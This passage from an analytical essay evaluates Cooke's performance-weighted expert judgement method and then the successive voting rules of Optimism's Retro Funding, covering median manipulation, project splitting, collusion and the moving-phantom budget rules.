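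These factors probably overstate the benefit, because two questions are too few to reveal overconfidence. The overconfident group in the example, whose ranges miss half the time, would have an average calibration score of 0.26 on two questions, compared with 0.56 for a perfectly calibrated group. Multiplying calibration by information would then give the overconfident group more than twice the careful group's score, although its calibration score on all ten questions was only 0.014. Colson and Cooke argue that the weakness of a short test affects both methods equally, but a short test favours whichever method has the narrower ranges.

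The Nebraska grant study seems to be an example of this. Performance weighting scored 0.05 across all ten questions, against 0.26 for equal weighting, yet it beat equal weighting by a factor of 1.73 in cross-validation. When Colson and Cooke held back half of the questions instead of a fifth, performance weighting still did better in 22 of the 33 studies, but the typical factor was 1.28.

### Closeness to the true value

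An agency that needs one value per project may care less about ranges than about how close the combined value is to the truth. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi compared three ways to get a single number from the experts' distributions:

- average the experts' medians,
- combine the distributions with equal weights and take the median,
- combine them with performance weights and take the median.

In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

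Over 570 predictions, averaging the experts' medians typically produced 1.65 times the error of performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times the error of equally weighted distributions. Combining distributions with equal weights thus cut the error by 32 per cent, and performance weights increased the reduction to 39 per cent. At one point the paper gives the latter figure as 65 per cent, a misreading of the ratio. Most of the improvement came from replacing an average with a kind of median. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12 per cent, and they were derived from the same questions used to measure the error. The comparison did not include the plain median of the experts' estimates, which might have achieved much of the gain without requiring experts to give ranges or answer test questions.

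Performance weighting also has some support out of sample. Colson and Cooke report that Eggstaff and co-authors divided the questions of 62 studies in every possible way. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions, though these predictions overlap heavily. This result doesn't depend on Cooke's scoring formula, so it partly answers the objection to judging performance by that formula. Cooke (2008), *Response to discussants*, reports that an earlier experiment found no significant difference in closeness.

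Newer work focuses on very large errors. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, reports that across the 49 studies the average error was 1,472 times the true value when experts' medians were averaged, compared with 3.8 times for equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times for performance-weighted ones. A few enormous misses dominate these averages. In 40 larger panels with 698 experts, averaging more experts' estimates tended to make the error slightly worse. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should not combine point estimates at all. That seems too strong, because extreme errors ruin the mean but the median works well even when errors follow a Cauchy distribution.

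### Are good experts good or lucky?

Weighting experts by their test scores is pointless if the scores differ only by luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested for this by shuffling the answers within each panel, which breaks up any consistent skill. For each question, they gave each artificial expert the answer of a randomly chosen panel member, and they repeated the process 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average calibration exceeded 95 per cent of the shuffled panels' averages in 20 of the 49 studies, when only two or three would be expected if skill didn't matter.

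So experts really do differ. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi treat this as evidence against the claim that equal weighting is at least as good. That doesn't follow, because a real difference can be too small to measure accurately enough for weighting to help, as in the forecast combination puzzle.

In a 2018 study of Arctic and Antarctic ice, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi recalculated the experts' weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

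### What the critics found

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method performs well on new questions and whether it encourages experts to be honest. He left out one question at a time, predicted it with weights from the others, and found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied by splitting the questions in each of 13 studies in half and using each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Lin and Cheng later applied Clemen's approach to larger sets of studies, and found a significant advantage for performance weighting in a set of 28 but not in a set of 40.

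Cooke objects that leaving out one question is biased against performance weighting, because it raises the weight of experts who answered that question badly. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 chance of landing heads and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weights, and the combined chance of tails is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of the missing tail drops to 0.32. The bias is real, but the example also shows that a single answer can change the weights a lot.

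Cooke uses the cut-off to encourage honesty, because with it experts can maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. But ten questions are too few to count as a long run, and the cut-off may make the combined estimates less accurate. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated panels of eight experts and judged the combinations on new questions, using a standard score other than Cooke's. Without a cut-off, performance weights reduced the error by 13 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, which left only one or two experts with much influence, the error ranged from 6 per cent lower to 1 per cent higher than with equal weights.

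Calleo's main concern is that the scoring treats related test questions as separate evidence. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge would make even a well-calibrated expert miss most of them. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions were worth about 11 independent ones, though the figure depends on how the analyst models the connections between them. Across 45 published studies, 75 per cent of 453 experts had a calibration score below 0.05. If each study's questions were worth only half as many independent ones, that share would fall to 53 per cent, and the weights would shift noticeably in 44 per cent of the studies.

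Researchers outside Cooke's group have found modest gains. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's model to 58 people in eight groups who had predicted 13 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the extent of coral bleaching. The median group's combined score rose only from 0.41 with equal weights to 0.50 or 0.60 with the optimised versions, even though the weights were set and scored on the same questions. Calibration hardly changed, and in some groups the optimised point estimates were less accurate than those of the median individual. In *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), Bolger and Rowe argue that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful. In the same exchange, Cooke objects in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that their criticism did not use the public data from real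 panels.

### Testing stakeholder groups

A city could write test questions about finished projects with measured results, such as how many people crossed a new bridge in its first year or how much power a solar roof produced. It could include other cities' projects so it wouldn't have to wait for its own results. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), an independent facilitator wrote the test questions from records of past price changes. A city also needs someone independent to write the questions, because whoever picks them can favour a group that knows the answers.

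Hemming and colleagues advise that test questions should require the same knowledge and have the same format as the real ones, and be neither easy to guess nor too hard. At least two people who know the subject should check the questions. The city would need a separate set for each subject, perhaps 30 or more questions for three subjects. Calleo's results suggest varying the questions within each set, rather than asking for the same figure in ten districts.

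The city would also have to teach the groups to express uncertainty in percentages. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi think the shortage of analysts who can run and explain the method is a bigger obstacle than the time it takes. But the city would no longer have to choose its experts by reputation or experience, which Hemming and colleagues also consider poor guides.

Groups could still have good reasons to object. If they do as badly on the test questions as most professional experts, the city will tell most of them that their estimates count for almost nothing. People invited to take part usually expect an equal say, and a group could fairly complain that it lost its say because of its answers to a few questions about bridges. The Brexit study presented individual answers and weights anonymously, but a city spending public money may have to publish them.

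A more serious problem, which minimum-variance weighting shares, is that an expert group could answer the test honestly to earn a high weight and then exaggerate the value of its own project. A group with more than half the weight can move the median of the combined distribution as far as it likes, and the careful group in the example has 96 per cent of the weight.

The city could reduce these problems by dropping the cut-off, capping each group's weight well below one half, and agreeing on the rule before anyone sees the scores. It should also use the weights only for estimates of a project's value to the whole community, because a group that does badly on the test may still know its own losses better than anyone else.

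## Optimism's Retro Funding: from mean to median to voters grouped by expertise

A community that doubts its groups' forecasts could wait until projects have delivered something and then reward them. Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has tried this on a large scale. In its Retroactive Public Goods Funding programme, or Retro Funding, selected community members called badgeholders or Citizens voted on how much OP, the network's currency, each project deserved for work already done. Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* credits Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin with the idea that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be.

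This kind of vote is close to a value estimate, except that all of a voter's figures must fit within one budget. Optimism combined the votes differently in almost every round.

### How the rule changed

Round 1 distributed about a million dollars by quadratic voting, which adds up the square roots of the amounts voters give to each project. Optimism switched to the mean for Round 2 in 2023. Badgeholders nominated about 200 projects and had to choose an amount for each, with few tools. According to Open Source Observer, which analyses the programme's data, everyone invented their own method, such as sharing spreadsheets to rate favourites.

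Round 3, later that year, was the largest. Over 600 projects passed a light check for spam, and 145 voters divided 30 million OP among them. A project's result was now the median of its votes, excluding blanks. Projects with fewer than 17 votes got nothing, and Optimism rescaled the other medians to add up to the budget. The median was meant to reduce the effect of outlying votes, according to *Making Optimism Retro Funding Strategyproof* (2024) by GovXS, a research group that the Optimism Foundation chose to evaluate the voting rules. Optimism's *RetroPGF Experimentation* lists two other advantages: preventing collusion and letting voters judge only projects in areas they know.

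Most voters left most projects blank. *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (2024) counts 21,813 votes on 643 projects, or about 34 votes per project.

The 17-vote minimum led projects near the threshold to campaign for votes. Optimism noted that projects sure of passing it did better if only their keenest supporters voted, because people who merely liked them would lower the median. Votes of zero also counted towards the minimum. If 16 supporters each gave a project 100,000 OP and an opponent voted zero, the opponent's vote was the seventeenth, so the project qualified with a median of 100,000 OP. Without that vote, it would have received nothing.

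Voters felt overwhelmed, and most thought that projects running on the blockchain had received too little. Round 4, in 2024, funded only such projects. Instead of judging each project, voters chose how much weight to give different measurements of project activity, and a formula turned the weights into awards. Optimism capped awards at 500,000 OP and removed any below 1,000. Voters found the new voting method much easier and generally thought the top projects' awards were fair, but the measurements didn't capture quality or momentum and worked poorly for some new kinds of application.

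Round 5, also in 2024, rewarded work on Ethereum and on the OP Stack, the software behind Optimism and related networks. Voters judged projects again, but each saw only the 20 to 30 projects in one of three categories. The result was based on the median percentage that voters gave each project within its category. Voters also chose the size of the round. *Joan's RPGF5 Reflections*, a voter's account, gives the range as 2 to 8 million OP. The maximum won with 62 of 111 votes.

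| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 145 | 108 | 111 |
| Projects | 643 | about 230 | 79 |
| Budget (OP) | 30 million | 10 million | 8 million |
| Largest award (OP) | 663,000 | 500,000 | 235,000 |

### Why splitting a project could pay

Cervone found in *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* that Round 5 had the flattest results of the five rounds. The top project, go-ethereum, received 2.5 times as much as the median project, whereas the ratio in Round 4 was about 38. The lowest award in Round 5, 37,000 OP, was larger than the awards to 70 per cent of Round 4 projects.

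Carl Cervone, a co-founder of Open Source Observer, offered an explanation in a forum discussion of its review. Many voters want to give something to every project that has had some impact, so they give 1 or 2 per cent to lots of small ones. Many are also wary of giving any project more than 10 per cent. A large project therefore gets many small votes and a few big ones, and the big ones barely move the median. Cervone estimated that a small project typically ends up with 1 to 2 per cent and a large one with 3 to 5 per cent. A large project that entered as five separate ones could then expect 5 to 10 per cent in total. He was writing from memory and said he had not checked the numbers.

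For example, five voters divide a category's budget between one large project and nineteen small ones. Three give every project 5 per cent. The fourth gives the large project 24 per cent and each small one 4 per cent, and the fifth gives the large project 43 per cent and each small one 3 per cent. The votes for the large project are 5, 5, 5, 24 and 43, so its median is 5 per cent, the same as for every small project.

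Now the large project applies as six smaller ones, which makes 25 applications. The first three voters again treat all applications alike and give each 4 per cent. The other two divide what they gave the large project equally among its six parts, so one gives each part 4 per cent and the other gives each about 7.2 per cent. The median for each part is 4 per cent, and the six together get 24 per cent.

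| Rule | Share with one application | Share with six applications |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 24% |
| Mean | 16.4% | 27.8% |

Splitting a project into several applications increases its funding under the mean too, because some voters give every application the same amount. But the gain is much larger under the median, which before the split did not reflect how highly the other two voters valued the large project.

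Some projects in Round 5 did gain by splitting. Cervone compares their awards in OP with those in Round 3, where large projects such as Protocol Guild received far more. But Round 3 had almost four times the budget and eight times as many projects, so shares of the budget are a better comparison.

| Project | Applications in Round 5 | Share of Round 3 | Share of Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol Guild | 1 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
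| go-ethereum | 1 | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Solidity | 1 | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| libp2p | 4 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Nethermind | 2 | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| Upnode | 3 | 0.2% | 3.6% |

All six shares rose, as expected with far fewer projects, but the shares of the three teams that split their work rose the most. The applications from libp2p and Upnode received about 95,000 OP each on average, roughly what a typical project received (the round's median award was 93,000). This doesn't prove that splitting caused the gains, because Round 5 rewarded a narrower kind of work and the teams may have done more of it.

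The flat results in Round 5 came from the ballots as well as the median. According to Cervone, 80 per cent of voters gave something to every project in their category, and only 26 per cent gave any project more than 12.5 per cent. A mean would have given the few large votes more weight, but it couldn't have produced a steep distribution from these ballots. Round 4 also used a median, yet its awards were steep because the measurements behind them differed enormously between projects.

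Open Source Observer concludes that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging by how much. In the forum discussion after Round 3, one participant noted that many awards were near 50,000 or 100,000 OP, and suggested that voters should only rank the projects, with awards set by a curve fixed in advance. Another objected that nobody could know the right curve beforehand, since a round might have one outstanding project or a thousand similar ones. A fixed curve would also encourage projects to split into several entries if it paid middling ranks well.

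### Votes close to zero

Leaving out blank votes seems fair to projects that few voters know, but it gives opponents a way to reduce an award at almost no cost to themselves. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, analyse this attack. Suppose n voters have supported a project and k opponents, who would otherwise have left it blank, each give it a tiny amount. The total hardly changes, but the mean now divides it by n + k instead of n, so the mean falls to

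n / (n + k)

of its former value. Five such votes against a project with twenty supporters cut its mean by a fifth.

The same k votes move the median down by about k/2 places in the order. How far its value falls depends on the gaps between votes. If a project has four votes of 2 per cent and five of 10 per cent, its median is 10 per cent. Adding two votes near zero lowers the median to 2 per cent, a fall of 80 per cent, while the mean falls by 18 per cent.

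The mean is easy to protect from opponents who attack a project by voting almost zero for it. If every blank counts as zero, such a vote changes almost nothing. Yu and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for the median, because the zeros could outnumber the real votes. In Round 3 an average project had votes from only about 34 of the 145 voters, so its median would have been zero if blanks had counted as zeros. Yu and colleagues suggest a minimum vote instead, which would make the attack harder.

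Yu and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations of 133 voters and 374 projects, with two kinds of collusion. In one, a few voters concentrated their votes on their favourites. In the other, several projects co-ordinated their supporters. To measure the damage, they summed the squared changes in each project's percentage share, divided by the sum of the squared original shares and multiplied by 100, so a score of 0 means that no project's share changed.

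| Rule | Colluding voters | Colluding projects |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting | 0.013 to 0.018 | about 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.4 to 0.5 | about 9,166 |
| Median | 0.04 to 0.07 | about 9,233 |

The median resisted a few colluding voters about ten times as well as the mean did, which fits its behaviour in the Libor and Euribor panels. The scores for colluding projects are harder to believe. If all 374 projects started with equal shares and four of them ended up splitting the whole budget, the score would be about 9,250. A small conspiracy can't cause that under the median, because bringing every other project's median close to zero takes about half of the voters. In the paper's formulas for this attack, voters outside the conspiracy keep their honest ballots under quadratic voting, but not under the mean or the median. The last column therefore compares different attacks, and it only weakly supports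 the paper's tentative recommendation of quadratic voting. The simulation also didn't test the attack on blank votes directly, since every simulated voter votes on every project.

Yu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting has its own weakness, because voters can gain by trading votes. If two voters with T tokens each back different projects, each project gets √T from its supporter. If both split their tokens equally between the two projects, each project gets 2√(T/2), which is 41 per cent more. Yu and colleagues suggest changing the voters often, so that nobody can count on a favour being returned.

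An attacker may not need to cast votes. GovXS's *Securing Retro Funding Against Malicious Behavior* uses a simulation with the real votes from Round 4 to show that persuading ten well-chosen voters to abstain could have raised one project's award by 30 per cent. The attacker would have needed to know how everyone was going to vote, which secret ballots make difficult.

GovXS also reports that a single voter with such knowledge could have "extracted" over 1.47 million OP for one project if Round 4 had used Round 3's rule. That figure seems to be the project's whole award, not the amount the voter added, because in GovXS's recalculation with rescaled medians and no cap, the largest project got 1.46 million OP from the votes as cast.

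### Fitting medians to a fixed budget

The median protects a single award against misreporting, but Retro Funding lost this protection because it had to divide a fixed budget among hundreds of projects. The projects' medians rarely add up to the budget, so Optimism multiplied them all by the same factor. A vote on one project could therefore affect the awards of all the others.

Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, give an example with three voters and three projects, shown here in percentages. (The third ballot adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

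| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 57 | 24 | 19 |
| Voter 2 | 39 | 48 | 13 |
| Voter 3 | 44 | 9 | 48 |
| Median | 44 | 24 | 19 |
| Rescaled median | 50.6 | 27.6 | 21.8 |

The medians add up to 87, so the rule divides each by 0.87. The gaps between this result and what voter 1 wants add up to a total distance of 12.85.

Voter 1 wants more for project 1 but can't raise its median of 44 by asking for more. However, voter 1's figures are the medians for the other two projects. If voter 1 reports 60, 20 and 20, the medians become 44, 20 and 20. These add up to 84, so rescaling them to total 100 raises project 1 to 52.4 and gives the others 23.8 each. Voter 1's distance from the result falls to 9.62.

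The simplest fix is to pay each project its median without rescaling. GovXS calculated that this would have paid out 9.15 million of the 10 million OP in Round 4. But the total can also exceed the budget or fall to zero. For example, if three voters each give the whole budget to a different project, all three medians are zero.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, found a way to reach the exact budget without rescaling. Moulin's rules add fixed ballots, called phantom voters, to the real ones. The 2019 method extends those rules by letting the phantom ballots change. With n voters there are n + 1 phantoms, and each has the same figure for every project. All the phantoms start at zero, which makes every median zero. They then rise towards 100 per cent, pulling the medians up, and stop when the medians add up to the budget.

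In one version, which Briman and colleagues call Majoritarian Phantoms, the phantoms rise one at a time. The example has three voters and so four phantoms. Once two phantoms have reached 100 and two are still at zero, they cancel out, and the medians are 44, 24 and 19, as before. When the third phantom has risen to 28, the figures for project 2 are 0, 9, 24, 28, 48, 100 and 100, so the median is 28. The median for project 3 is also 28, and for project 1 it is still 44. The three medians add up to 100, so the phantom stops. If voter 1 misreports 60, 20 and 20, the result is still 44, 28 and 28.

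Freeman and colleagues prove that no voter can gain by misreporting under such a rule. Suppose first that the phantoms stay where they were when the voter was honest. A false report can then only move medians away from what the voter wants, as with a single median. The phantoms must then shift until the medians add up to the budget again. If the false report moved the medians by 5 points in total, this shift can bring the result back towards the voter's ideal by at most 5 points, so the result is no closer to that ideal than it would have been with an honest report.

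The proof assumes that voters judge a result by its total distance from their ideal division of the money. A biased voter who wants the whole budget to go to one project can still honestly say so, and the rule will count that ballot like any other. The rule can also leave some voters further from their ideal. For example, voter 1's distance from 44, 28 and 28 is 26, twice what it was with rescaled medians and honest votes.

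Majoritarian Phantoms minimises the total distance from the ballots, which can be hard on minorities. If 100 voters want all the money for one school and 99 want it for another, the first school gets everything. Freeman and colleagues therefore propose a second version, in which the phantoms rise together and stay evenly spaced. This would split the money between the schools in proportion to their number of supporters. If three voters want to divide a budget 0/50/50, 50/50/0 and 90/0/10, the phantoms stop at 0, 20, 40 and 60, and the result is 40/40/20.

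The second version may pick a division when another would be better for one voter and no worse for the rest. Freeman and colleagues prove that Majoritarian Phantoms is the only moving-phantom rule that always avoids this drawback. It isn't proportional, so a community using a moving-phantom rule has to choose between avoiding the drawback and having proportionality.

Briman and colleagues, who are also the GovXS team, tested Majoritarian Phantoms against the rules of Rounds 1 to 4, using artificial ballots and the votes from Round 4. It was the most resistant to manipulation: changing the outcome by bribing or removing voters was harder, and small changes in the votes had less effect. Its awards were only the third closest to the "ground truth", after those of quadratic voting and the mean, and its differences from the median rules on that measure were small and often not statistically significant.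 The ground truth was a set of shares that the computer had mixed into every artificial ballot, so the test doesn't show whether real voters recognise useful projects.

In Round 4, the cap on awards mattered much more than the choice between rescaled medians and Majoritarian Phantoms. In GovXS's recalculation, the largest project would have received 1.46 million OP with rescaled medians, 1.39 million with Majoritarian Phantoms and 1.33 million with plain medians. Optimism's cap limited it to 500,000 OP.

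### Testing experts against other voters

Optimism also used Round 5 to test whether experts make better decisions than other voters about highly technical projects. It measured expertise with an algorithm that scored people's activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, by how closely it related to the OP Stack. The organisers invited 30 outsiders, whose median rank was 111 among some 74,000 GitHub users, as guest voters, and divided the existing Citizens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The voters were 56 experts, including 27 guests, and 55 non-experts. Optimism assigned them to the three project categories at random.

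The two groups voted differently. Cervone measured how unequally each voter divided the money. Experts cast 17 of the 22 most unequal ballots, and non-experts cast 21 of the 36 most equal ones. Experts largely agreed on which projects were best but not on how much they deserved. Non-experts agreed less about the best projects and spread the money more evenly across projects. If only experts had voted, go-ethereum would have received 146,000 more OP. The groups differed least on research and development, where Cervone suspects that even the experts struggled to tell projects apart.

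After the round, voters saw both groups' allocations. About 80 per cent of survey respondents preferred the experts' version, according to Cervone's notes from the review meeting. Experts were half of the electorate, so some of this support may have been experts approving their own choices. But if everyone had answered and every expert had preferred the experts' version, a total of 80 per cent would still have required about 60 per cent of the non-experts to prefer it.

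The survey measured approval rather than accuracy. Non-experts may have recognised a better allocation when they saw one, or they may have deferred to people they believed knew more. Telling which is true would require knowing what the projects were worth to Optimism, and nobody knows that. Paying for past work removes the uncertainty about whether a project will succeed, but it doesn't measure the benefit. Open Source Observer admits that it has no data showing that retroactive funding produces better results than other kinds.

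The design also doesn't establish why the groups differed. Optimism called the low-scoring Citizens a control group, but it couldn't assign expertise at random, so the experts may have differed from them in other ways. People scored higher if they worked on the same kind of software they were judging. They know more about it, but they may also value it more highly than its users do. Voters had to skip projects in which they had a conflict of interest, and logged 19 conflicts against 2,926 votes, but this rule wouldn't catch a general preference for one's own field. GovXS's *Optimism Retro Funding* evaluation adds that if the voting rule rewards misreporting, the experts' votes may not show what they really thought.

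Optimism pooled the experts' and non-experts' votes without giving experts more weight, so each project's median lay between the two groups' medians. Minimum-variance weighting would have required a measure of each voter's errors, which a GitHub score doesn't provide.

One participant in the forum discussion objected to the experiment on democratic grounds, arguing that it is unfair to give people power, forbid them to talk to the experts and then decide that they are not up to the task. Joan, who voted as a non-expert, confirms that Optimism had told experts not to interact with non-experts. The participant argued that citizens become good judges by having responsibility, discussing the projects and asking experts for help, and that without power they have little reason to learn. The participant accepted that citizens might delegate their votes to experts, but only by choice and for one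 round at a time.

This objection is partly about who should decide, which no measure of accuracy could settle. It is also about a limit of the experiment, since the result applies only to non-experts without advice. Keeping the groups apart was necessary to see how their judgements differed, and it kept one group's errors from spreading to the other. Optimism could have added a third group of non-experts who could question the experts before voting. Another participant was less sympathetic, and compared non-experts judging this software to a high-school student choosing the Nobel Prize winner in chemistry.

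### Algorithms, then a pause

In 2025 Optimism had Citizens vote on algorithms instead of valuing projects themselves (Open Source Observer, 2025). The choices included an algorithm that favoured fast-growing projects and one that favoured projects with steady activity. The winning algorithm calculated the awards from public data, and its designers adjusted it in response to feedback. By July 2025, the part of the programme for application builders had awarded 6.6 million OP.

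The programme then shrank. In its *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*, Optimism's Budget Board at first recommended up to 20 million OP for the season, including 8 million for application builders. The final proposal for those builders, the Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025), capped their funding at 1.35 million OP and passed on 30 July.

On 8 January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that Retro Funding would not run for at least twelve months. The stated reason was a new focus on business customers and on developing the OP Stack itself, not a fault in the voting rules. Optimism had also concluded that co-ordinating many separate teams was inefficient and did little for decentralisation where it mattered. About 775 million OP was still reserved for Retro Funding, and the Optimism Foundation's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) said the Foundation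 would propose using some or all of it for other purposes.

In June 2026, the Optimism Foundation's *Governance Update #12* also indefinitely suspended the Citizens' House, whose members had voted on the awards. It cited low and falling participation. One reader replied that without a house where votes are independent of token ownership, the largest token holders could gradually take control.
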